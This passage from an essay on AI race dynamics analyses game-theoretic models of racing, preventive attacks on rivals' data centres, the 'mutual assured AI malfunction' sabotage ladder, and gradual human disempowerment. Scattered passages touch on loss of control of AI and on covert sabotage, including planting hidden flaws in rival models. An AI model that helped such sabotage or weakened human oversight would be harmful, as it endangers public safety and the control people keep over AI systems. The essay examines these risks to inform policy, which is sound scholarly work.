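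Abraham and colleagues assume that one reckless country creates as much danger as two, and acknowledge that a different assumption could change the result. They also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and both countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. With *c* at 2, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 0.4. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, cooperation is stable when the normal pace earns at least about 0.04 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50 per cent, the normal pace must earn at least 0.4 more. Cooperation therefore becomes harder as AGI approaches. If accelerating earns more in the meantime, as it may for companies selling their latest models, cooperation is harder from the start.

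Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. On those assumptions, they argue, a rival might go to war to stop the project. A technology able to defeat a great power's military would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could dominate their own country, which would undermine the democracy that an American project was meant to protect.

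Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint a value of 10, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and holding back alone 0. With these values, a state does better to hold back if its rival has more than an 11 per cent chance of doing the same. The numbers are only illustrative, and an authoritarian government might mind a concentration of power less than a democracy would. In another of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, China has a 20 per cent chance of building it, which would be as bad for American survival as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would then race. An agreement that reduced China's chance to below 10 per cent would reverse that decision.

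### How bad would losing control have to be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* presents a model in which the harm from a catastrophe can deter a state from racing even when its rival is racing. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Every state suffers a loss of *C* in a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins.

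The paper describes four possible "worlds". Three of them can arise between equally capable states. When *W* is 1 and the paper's measure of technological uncertainty is 0.1, its formulas give these results:

| Cost of catastrophe *C* | Outcome for equally capable states |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race ("Preemption") |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it trusts the other to pause ("Trust") |
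| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, whatever they expect of each other ("Safe Harmony") |

The fourth world, "Subversion", requires unequal states. Suppose the stronger state would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the stronger state is confident enough of winning to pause whatever its rival does. The weaker state races, because cutting corners gives it the best chance of winning. Trust would not solve this problem, since the weaker state would race even if it were certain that the stronger one had paused.

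The first boundary in the table, *C* = 1.6, is fairly low. At that value, losing control is 1.6 times as far below a safe defeat as a safe victory is above it. A government that thought superintelligence might kill everyone could easily put *C* higher. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity by igniting the atmosphere. Leaders who fear foreign domination almost as much as extinction would put *C* much lower. Katzke and Futerman judge that there is currently little room for a pause, but that governments are starting to take the danger more seriously.

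The upper boundary, 8.9, is less convincing. It exists because a state that pauses still has an 18 per cent chance of beating a racing rival, and would then build a safe AI. Its pause therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent. A state that stopped work entirely would have almost no chance of winning, so its pause would do little to reduce the risk. Tan assumes that a follower's restraint makes no difference, which is why the size of the catastrophe cancels out in Tan's model but not in this one.

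The 15 per cent figure is also uncertain. The paper bases it on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These answers are personal judgements about an event with no precedent. If the risk were 5 per cent, the lower boundary would rise from 1.6 to about 2.9, so the states would need to fear catastrophe more before they paused.

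Bostrom's hypothesis requires devastation to be extremely likely, and a 15 per cent risk falls far short of that. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that systems built after the first AGI could also cause a catastrophe. If five successive systems each carried an independent 15 per cent risk, the total risk would be 56 per cent. The total could be lower if success with one system taught developers how to make the next one safe, or higher if each system were harder to control than the last.

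### Would winning be decisive?

In all these models, the incentive to race weakens as the gap between winning and losing shrinks. Tan assumes that the follower gets almost nothing, and many advocates of racing agree. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state to build AGI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that domination may require a very long lead. A state with AI at level 30 on some capability scale might overpower a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29. Catching up may also be easier than advancing the frontier, and a laggard can train its own system on the outputs of the leader's, or perhaps steal the leader's model. They report that on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, while only level 5 would stop a determined attack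 by a well-resourced state.

A technical lead also has to translate into military power. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied earlier general-purpose technologies and concluded that AI was unlikely to produce military dominance quickly. An army still needs many weapons, and factories take time to build them. Fearon argues that even superintelligence would probably not let a state escape nuclear retaliation, which also suggests that losing the race would be survivable.

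The main counterargument is that AI could speed up AI research, turning a small lead into an enormous one before rivals can respond. Rendall and colleagues write that the early stages of this process are arguably visible in the work AI coding agents already do for AI developers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would make humans more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no state would have the advantage. That risk lowers the value of winning, but would not reassure a government that expected its rival to keep control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not consider any of these arguments conclusive.

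Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their case by revising a prisoner's dilemma. Each state initially gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. They lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the risks, and of racing alone from 4 to 3 because victory may not be decisive. A state now does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back. But if its rival races, it still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so any chance that the rival will race makes racing the better choice. Restraint is better only if cooperation brings additional benefits or a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race, and they argue that both are true. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think such certainty is unrealistic.

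### Is China racing?

For the United States, the relevant rival is China, and there is little evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way. Their evidence was that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were releasing many leading models for anyone to download. They cited Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence about its spending showed that it was pursuing such a race. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

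There is some evidence on the other side, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that critics of a pause point to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a plan to work towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan does not show what the Chinese government intends, but it could become the basis for a national effort. Abraham and colleagues suggest that China may be more interested in spreading AI through its economy than in building the most advanced models. That would give it less reason to launch a dangerous system just to be first, although wide use of AI could help it catch up later.

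American leaders talk much more openly about a race. In 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as declaring in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins. These slogans may persuade Chinese leaders that the United States will race, and so give China a reason to start, though they do not prove that the US government would accept a high risk of losing control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that belief in a race could become self-fulfilling in this way.

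Companies may race even if governments do not, and Bostrom's footnote is about developers, which can be companies. Google co-founder Sergey Brin has urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded a team that worked on controlling very advanced AI, after both of the team's leaders resigned. Tan takes such closures as evidence that developers are trading safety for speed, though a company may close a team for other reasons.

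A race between American companies is easier to stop than one between states, because a single government has authority over all the companies. It could require them all to meet the same safety standard, so that none would lose its lead by being careful. But the government may hesitate if it believes slowing its own companies would let China win. OpenAI has used this argument against some proposed regulations, including rules on the use of copyrighted material.

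## Would states attack a rival's AI project?

A state that expects a rival to dominate it with superintelligence may attack the rival's AI project while it still can. Such an attack would be preventive, not pre-emptive, because the danger still lies in the future. The most likely targets are data centres, which house the specialized chips that developers use to train and run AI models. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on AI and national power, describes such targeting as plausible and refers to the target lists of airfields and missile silos that militaries kept in the Cold War. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but during a wider conflict with the United States, not to stop an AI project.

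A preventive attack on a rival's AI project belongs to Type-2a only if it could escalate, most plausibly into nuclear war, because destroying a data centre would not in itself devastate civilization. The United States and China together have about 1.75 billion people, so a war confined to the two countries would have to kill about two-thirds of them to reach Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity. A smaller war could reach the threshold by causing a nuclear winter or a long economic collapse. The attacker would want neither, but it would be taking a risk on everyone else's behalf, as the Manhattan Project's leaders do in Castle Bravissimo.

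### When would an attack be worth the risk?

If a government thinks domination by a rival would be as bad as nuclear war, it has reason to attack when doing so lowers the chance of domination by more than it raises the chance of nuclear war. If an attack would cut the chance of domination from 50 to 30 per cent, the government should accept up to 20 percentage points of extra nuclear risk. If the government thinks the chance of domination is only 5 per cent, even an attack that eliminated it could not justify more than 5 points. Delaying the rival's project by six months gains little unless the attacker uses the time to catch up or negotiate, because the project will probably still finish.

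In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) identify variables that affect the risk of preventive war and apply them to three AGI scenarios. They judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They find that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

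The second finding can be explained by what leaders know at each stage. A state that attacks before AGI exists has to act on a forecast, but once one state has AGI, leaders can see what it does. The state with AGI may also be better able to limit retaliation. The finding is surprising at first because a state that has fallen behind seems to have more to fear.

Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that states would attack. Leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a project, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government would be more likely to take such a risk again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes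 a large share of the world's advanced chips, and an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In the best-known proposal on the subject, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat the threat of attack as a way to keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after nuclear "mutual assured destruction". Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state has two reasons to stop a rival's bid for superintelligence: the rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of its AI, and the AI may endanger everyone if it doesn't. They conclude that states will disable any project that seems to pose an unacceptable risk.

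The proposal describes a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with training data, chips or model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so that the finished AI performs poorly.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets, for example with missiles.
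5. Broader hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Covert sabotage has a precedent in Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. Sabotage of an AI project may be hard to recognize because the results of training are difficult to predict even without interference. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage stabilizes the rivalry, because a state that expects its rivals to wreck its project has little reason to race. Governments don't need a treaty for this, only a shared understanding of their situation. Hendrycks and colleagues consider MAIM the default because a large project is hard to protect. Data centres above ground cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and push the total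 cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

Some of their other recommendations are meant to keep a limited attack from becoming a war. States would explain the ladder in advance, so nobody mistook a cyberattack for the start of something larger. They would build data centres far from cities and open them to inspection, perhaps by AI systems that reported only whether a site was following the rules. They would also agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in a 1972 treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades, and they hope it will give states time and reason to develop ways to check on each other, so that AI can advance without provoking attacks.

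Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a game between the United States and China and reaches a less reassuring result. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but when the two states play only once, deterrence fails and the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Allowing pre-emptive strikes makes the game even less stable. Root finds that shared dangers, such as people misusing AI or AI pursuing the wrong goals, could create conditions for cooperation.

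### Would the threat be credible?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised several objections in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, and Mazarr later restated them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be reliable enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state might also reach superintelligence before it was attacked and use it to prevent the attack. Worst of all, each side would watch the other with near paranoia, ready to start a war over ambiguous signs.

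Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, collects plausible answers to some of these objections. An attacker may not need to hit hundreds of targets, because a small number of sites hold much of the computing power. Deterrence also doesn't always need a precise threshold. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, but the possibility still restrains it. A state that began with cyberattacks would also show what it would not tolerate before it resorted to missiles. And if AI took months or years to progress to superintelligence, rivals would probably notice in time.

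Delaney divides the argument for MAIM into three premises, with China as the potential attacker, and estimates the probability of each assuming the previous ones hold.

| Premise | Probability | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% | Nuclear deterrence may survive superintelligence |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | China may fear escalation, or expect to catch up anyway |
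| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or continue at protected sites |

Together these give about a 25 per cent chance that the threat works as its proponents expect. For a Type-2a vulnerability, the more important case is the one in which the last premise fails, so that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. Delaney's figures imply a 17 per cent chance of this. Even if half of those confrontations ended in full-scale nuclear war, the total risk would be about 8 per cent, which is terrible but far from making devastation extremely likely. The figures are one researcher's guesses, and the premises are not fully independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

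Missiles would be the most dangerous means of attack. Delaney notes that China apparently has no long-range missiles that the United States would recognize as conventionally armed, so American leaders might mistake a missile attack on a data centre for a nuclear one. China might hold back for that reason. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

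Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should therefore not want AI companies to adopt the strongest cybersecurity. Rivals could then see what the companies were doing and disrupt it without missiles. This conflicts with *Superintelligence Strategy*'s aim of keeping terrorists from stealing powerful models, because a company can't easily let Chinese intelligence into its systems while keeping everyone else out.

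### How does it differ from nuclear deterrence?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that sabotage threats can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's AI development and can disrupt it. These conditions differ from those for nuclear deterrence.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat should prevent | A nuclear attack | A rival's bid for superintelligence |
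| How visible that is | Usually unmistakable once weapons explode | Gradual, partly secret and open to dispute |
| When a state carries out the threat | After the attack | Before the rival finishes |
| What has to survive | The weapons needed to retaliate | The ability to sabotage |

Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. Peace then depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both being able to. The more serious difference is timing. A government with secure nuclear forces can wait for better information because it can still respond later, but one that waits too long to sabotage a superintelligence project may lose its chance, so it has reason to act on weak evidence.

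Hendrycks and a co-author, Adam Khoja, replied to their critics that the comparison with nuclear deterrence was loose and that the argument does not depend on it. Their reply answers the complaint about the analogy, but a state still has to decide when to attack.

An attacker would also struggle to know whether it had succeeded. Bombs can destroy chips without destroying the knowledge of how to build an AI, and developers may have copies of the model elsewhere. Delaney points out that a determined country might continue its project in underground data centres or spread the training of one model across many sites. Sabotage could still have a lasting effect if it made the victim distrust its own AI. For example, China could insert hidden flaws into American models, or merely claim to have done so, and the United States might then hesitate to use those models militarily.

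### Should states protect their data centres?

The alternative to MAIM is to make an attack less worthwhile. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also disperse, conceal and defend its data centres, so that a rival would gain little by breaking the promise. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, drawing on the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes. Their strategy does not aim to win the AI race or to slow it.

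Resilience reduces the benefit of a preventive attack, but it also removes the restraint MAIM is supposed to provide. A state with well-protected data centres can race towards superintelligence with less fear of interruption, which may alarm its rivals even more. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of fortification could cause this alarm. A rival might attack before the protection was complete.

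The better choice depends on how quickly AI gives a state power over others. Mazarr expects progress to come in many steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no country could gain complete dominance at a single moment. Rivals would then have time to adapt, and protecting data centres would be unlikely to provoke them. If AI instead sped up its own development enough to give one state a large lead quickly, protecting that state's data centres would look much more like preparation for domination.

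### Do beliefs matter more than facts?

Leaders would have to decide whether to attack before anyone knew how much power superintelligence would give a state. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that this uncertainty could lead to war even if AI cannot give anyone lasting dominance, because a rival may still believe the threat is real. The later version of Burdette and Demelash's study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, links the highest odds of attack to leaders' beliefs. The newsletter Import AI summarizes the study as finding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

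Such beliefs may be wrong. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten the existence of the United States, partly because American nuclear weapons keep the country secure. If so, China's weapons should protect it from American AI in the same way, and a preventive attack by either side would be unnecessary. It would also be extremely dangerous, because a state that attacked because it expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would be attacking while its rival's deterrent still worked.

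Exercises and games give some idea of how people with these beliefs might act. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would require the US government to bypass its usual procedures. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports on a board game about the AI race, in which players represent governments and companies. Players whose governments think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. Players risk nothing by starting an imaginary war, so these results are better evidence of which arguments people find persuasive than of how likely an attack is.

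Officials are starting to hear such options discussed in public. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at another Washington think tank, recommends that the US government run an exercise to work out when and how it might try to keep China from reaching AGI. Stokes has said that the possible measures include espionage and military strikes on data centres. An entry in an AI incident database, OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), makes this sound like a call for war. The paper recommends only studying such measures, and it also recommends diplomatic talks with China about AI. But a Chinese official who saw only the headline might conclude that American data centres were a legitimate target too.

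Stokes's own analysis weakens the case for an attack. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, since turning it into wealth and power might cost too much or fail. Stokes also finds that AGI is a rising priority for Beijing, but that China's AI community does not treat it as the central goal, whereas Silicon Valley does. If the United States attacked because it assumed China was about to win a decisive race, it could therefore be wrong about both China's intentions and the advantage AGI would bring.

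Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reduce the danger by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A rival has reason to attack only if it believes that decisive dominance is possible, that the United States is on track to achieve it, and that the United States would use it. If the rival gives each a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, it faces a 12.5 per cent chance of domination. Persuading it that the United States would use its dominance with only a 20 per cent chance lowers the total to 5 per cent. A government that considered domination as bad as nuclear war would then accept at most 5 percentage points of extra nuclear risk to prevent it.

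As with any rising state, it would be hard to make such a promise credible. An overwhelmingly powerful country might be able to break it later with almost no consequences, and by then it might have different leaders. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how American AI models behave, but Delaney doubts that it would accept such limits. The promise would also have to cover private companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google-owned DeepMind, as evidence of American state power.

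Mazarr thinks neither government currently expects a sudden strategic defeat, and that seeing that progress is gradual will calm them. This is reassuring only while progress looks gradual from the outside. Import AI points to a dilemma for government advisers, since explaining how powerful AI may become could prepare leaders for it or give them a reason to attack. Keeping quiet seems worse, because leaders who first grasped the possibility during a crisis would have little time to check whether it was true or to find a response other than force.

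## How does the category bear on structural risk?

Writers on AI policy use the term "structural risk" for great harm that AI could do through a long series of reasonable decisions by people who want no harm and whose systems work as designed. A government's decision to bomb a rival's data centres, by contrast, is a single identifiable event. Structural risk overlaps with Bostrom's Type-2 vulnerabilities, but the two ideas differ in scope.

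### Pressure from the situation

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed a structural perspective because they found the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents too narrow. Misuse means that somebody uses AI unethically, and an accident means that a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and on one person or system that could have behaved differently. A structural explanation examines the incentives and surroundings that made that step likely. It fits best where changing one actor's behaviour would leave the risk much the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914, whose interlocking timetables pushed governments to mobilize quickly and completely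 or not at all. Historians still debate how much the railways contributed to the war, but the trains ran as intended and nobody had to misuse them.

AI can change the situation states are in, for example by making nuclear forces easier to find, and an existing situation can also make AI more dangerous. In 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

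### What Type-2 adds

The concepts of Type-2 vulnerability and structural risk both attribute harm to incentives that would move ordinary people, but Bostrom's category also requires the harm to be at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity. Zwetsloot and Dafoe count monopolies, job losses and the erosion of privacy among the possible structural harms of AI, and the Uber crash killed one person. None of these comes near that threshold, so Type-2 covers only the most extreme part of structural risk.

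Bostrom's two types also differ in how many actors it takes to cause the disaster, with a few powerful ones in Type-2a and a great many in Type-2b. Type-2b is the more purely structural of the two, and the avalanche comparison fits it better. Bostrom writes that one actor's decision to be more cautious would do "basically nothing" about a Type-2b vulnerability, but says only that it "may not help much" with Type-2a. If two states are arming purely out of fear, a lasting change in one of them could end the danger.

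The number of actors also matters for remedies, since only a remedy for Type-2a has to reach every one of them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish pressures within a country from pressures between countries. Courts and regulators with enough money and competence can change domestic pressures, but no authority stands above states to change international ones. The two distinctions are most useful together, since thousands of firms in one country are easier to regulate than thousands spread across fifty.

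### Sorting AI cases

A developer that launches a superintelligence before it is safe belongs to Type-2a, because that one decision could be ruinous. So does a state that lets AI control its nuclear retaliation. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a scenario in which militaries automate their responses to attack one step at a time. Their leaders would prefer less automation, but do not trust their adversaries to hold back. Eventually one system reports an attack that isn't happening, and the automated systems fight a war before anyone can work out how it started. The handover is gradual, but it is still Type-2a, because only a few states take part and any one of them can start the war.

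The same work gives an example of how leaders might justify such a step. In the example, leaders believe that superhuman AI weapons carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, but that without them they have a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. If the weapons removed all risk of defeat, the gamble would look worthwhile to anyone who considered the catastrophe less than 9.9 times as bad as losing.

Thousands of firms that each hand a little more control to AI fit Type-2b. Cases in between are harder to sort, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI systems run the world's payments, electricity and food distribution, and the firms that own them, all the same size, employ people to check the systems' decisions. If more than half of the firms stop checking, errors will spread faster than anyone can correct them, and civilization will collapse. A firm saves 2 by dismissing its checkers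 and loses 10 in a collapse. It thinks each of the other firms has a 50% chance of dismissing theirs.

A firm's choice affects the outcome only if it decides whether more than half of the firms stop checking. With twelve firms, this happens when exactly six of the other eleven have stopped.

| Number of firms | Chance that one firm's choice is decisive | Expected loss from that choice | What a selfish firm does |
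|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.08 | Stops checking |
| 12 | 23% | 2.3 | Keeps checking |
| 1 | 100% | 10 | Keeps checking |

The case with 10,000 firms is a clear Type-2b. Each firm gains by dismissing its checkers, but together they destroy the economy they depend on. In the case with a single firm, that firm could cause the collapse alone, so the case would be Type-2a if the saving were larger than 10. The case with a dozen firms fits neither type well. None of them can cause a collapse alone, but each has about 8 per cent of the business, which is too much to count as "individually insignificant" in Bostrom's sense.

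Each of the dozen firms also has a reason for restraint that the 10,000 lack, because its own choice might be decisive, but this reason is fragile. If a firm thought each of the others had a 90 per cent chance of dismissing its checkers, its own choice would be decisive less than 0.3 per cent of the time, and it would dismiss its own checkers. The same is true if it thought the chance was only 10 per cent, because it would then rely on the others' caution.

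The classification can change even if the number of firms stays the same. If all 10,000 firms rent their AI from one supplier that builds the checks into its product, the supplier can remove every check at once. It has an incentive to do so if it can collect more from the savings than it expects to lose in a collapse. The vulnerability that looked like Type-2b is then Type-2a, and regulators have one company to watch instead of thousands.

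### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how a diffuse disaster might happen. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests largely because they need people to function. In an economy, for example, people earn money by working and influence what firms produce by spending it. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending.

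If AI does most work better and more cheaply than people, that influence shrinks. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. People stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which speeds up the replacement. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them, much as governments with large oil revenues can often ignore theirs. Culture also loses a safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, but one that AI systems spread could outlast the people it harmed. None of these changes requires an AI to seek power or disobey anyone.

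The argument resembles Type-2b in that many people and institutions follow local incentives and nobody intends the result. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents and no single defining event. But competition makes the problem harder than in Bostrom's income model. Someone in that model who refuses a harmful way to save money loses only the saving, while a firm that refuses to automate may shrink. If automated firms start with 10 per cent of a market and grow 20 per cent faster each year than the rest, they will have half the market after about 12 years, even if no manager ever changes policy. With a 5 per cent advantage, it would take about 45 years.

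The damage can also weaken the institutions that would have to repair it. Voters harmed by carbon emissions can still elect a government that will limit those emissions. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, however, people who have lost their wages may ask the state to share the profits from AI. This would replace their income but leave them dependent on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. A country that limited AI to protect its citizens' influence might fall behind countries that did not.

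The outcome may not meet Bostrom's definition of devastation. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative" disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose control over their future, from "absolute" disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI outbids them for land, energy and raw materials. Only the absolute form would be likely to kill 15 per cent of humanity, and in the relative form GDP might grow very fast. But a permanent loss of control could still ruin humanity's long-term prospects, so relative disempowerment could satisfy the stricter version of Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns those prospects, without satisfying the ordinary one.

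The likelihood of these outcomes depends on whether AI can replace people in nearly all kinds of work. Workers' share of American GDP stayed stable through a century of automation, which gives some reason to doubt that it can. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and let people move to more complex ones, whereas AI might do the complex ones too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. An interruption would give governments time to respond, but Kulveit and colleagues think nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

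If the danger is real, it weakens the case for racing to build AI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include it among the catastrophic risks that would remain even if every AI system did what its users wanted. A state that won the race and kept control of its AI would still face this danger.

The similarity to Type-2b is not evidence that Bostrom's paper shaped this literature. Kulveit and colleagues cite two of Bostrom's earlier works but not the 2019 paper, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* cites nothing by Bostrom. Bostrom thanks Dafoe for comments but does not cite Dafoe's article with Zwetsloot, and that article does not mention the vulnerable world hypothesis. Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) does list a 2018 draft of Bostrom's paper in its references. It also uses the labels "Type 2a" and "Type 2b", but for unsafe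 development races and the economic displacement of humans. These types resemble Bostrom's only loosely and belong to a separate scheme, in which every type numbered 2 is a social condition that makes an AI disaster more likely.

### When rulers no longer need their people

Even dictators need human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. In a note to the 2019 paper, Bostrom considers what might happen if dictators no longer needed them. He describes a special case of Type-2a in which several regimes together reach the threshold of devastation by killing their own populations. He supposes, on an extremely pessimistic view of political leaders, that they would kill a large part of their people to keep power or gain resources. Today this would usually backfire, because it would cause revolts and wreck the economy. But a centralized AI police force could put down the revolts, and robots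 could replace the workers.

Bostrom adds that the same technology would probably weaken the motive for mass killing. Rulers with such a police force could stay in power without it. Automation would also make the country so much richer that a smaller share of its income could give every citizen a high standard of living. If income rose tenfold, for instance, consumption that had taken 70 per cent of it would take only 7 per cent.

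This is a good reason to doubt that rulers would kill for security or money. It is a weaker reason for doubt if a ruler hates part of the population, or is in a close contest with another state and wants the remaining 7 per cent for weapons. People could also die from government neglect. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario requires only that the state loses little by ignoring its citizens.

The note also makes the boundary of Type-2a less clear. Only China and India have more than 1.2 billion people, so any other regime would need accomplices to reach 15 per cent of humanity. Elsewhere in the paper, a Type-2a disaster needs only one actor. If regimes that can reach the threshold only by acting together count as Type-2a, a dozen large firms could count as well.

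### How much room is there for choice?

Explaining a disaster by incentives can make it look harder to avoid than it was. Uber's engineers were under pressure, but they could have left the brake on, and their managers could have judged them differently. Voters and legislators also help set the incentives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that competition among AI developers does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though evidence that these work in the long term is limited.

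The usual reply is that choices made against competitive pressure tend not to last. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2015 article in which Dafoe argued that people may be free to make uncompetitive choices for a time, but economic and military competition still constrains the large-scale outcome. They also cite MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that competition forces states to adopt whatever works, even if their people suffer for it.

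This reply is more convincing for Type-2b than for Type-2a. In a market with thousands of firms, competitors replace those that fall behind, so the views of any one manager hardly matter. Great powers are few and seldom disappear, and a state with secure nuclear weapons can fall behind for years without being conquered. Its leaders therefore have more freedom to refuse a dangerous technology, and domestic politics can decide whether they do. Their choice may still depend on a rival's. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the former Pentagon official Bob Work, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed.

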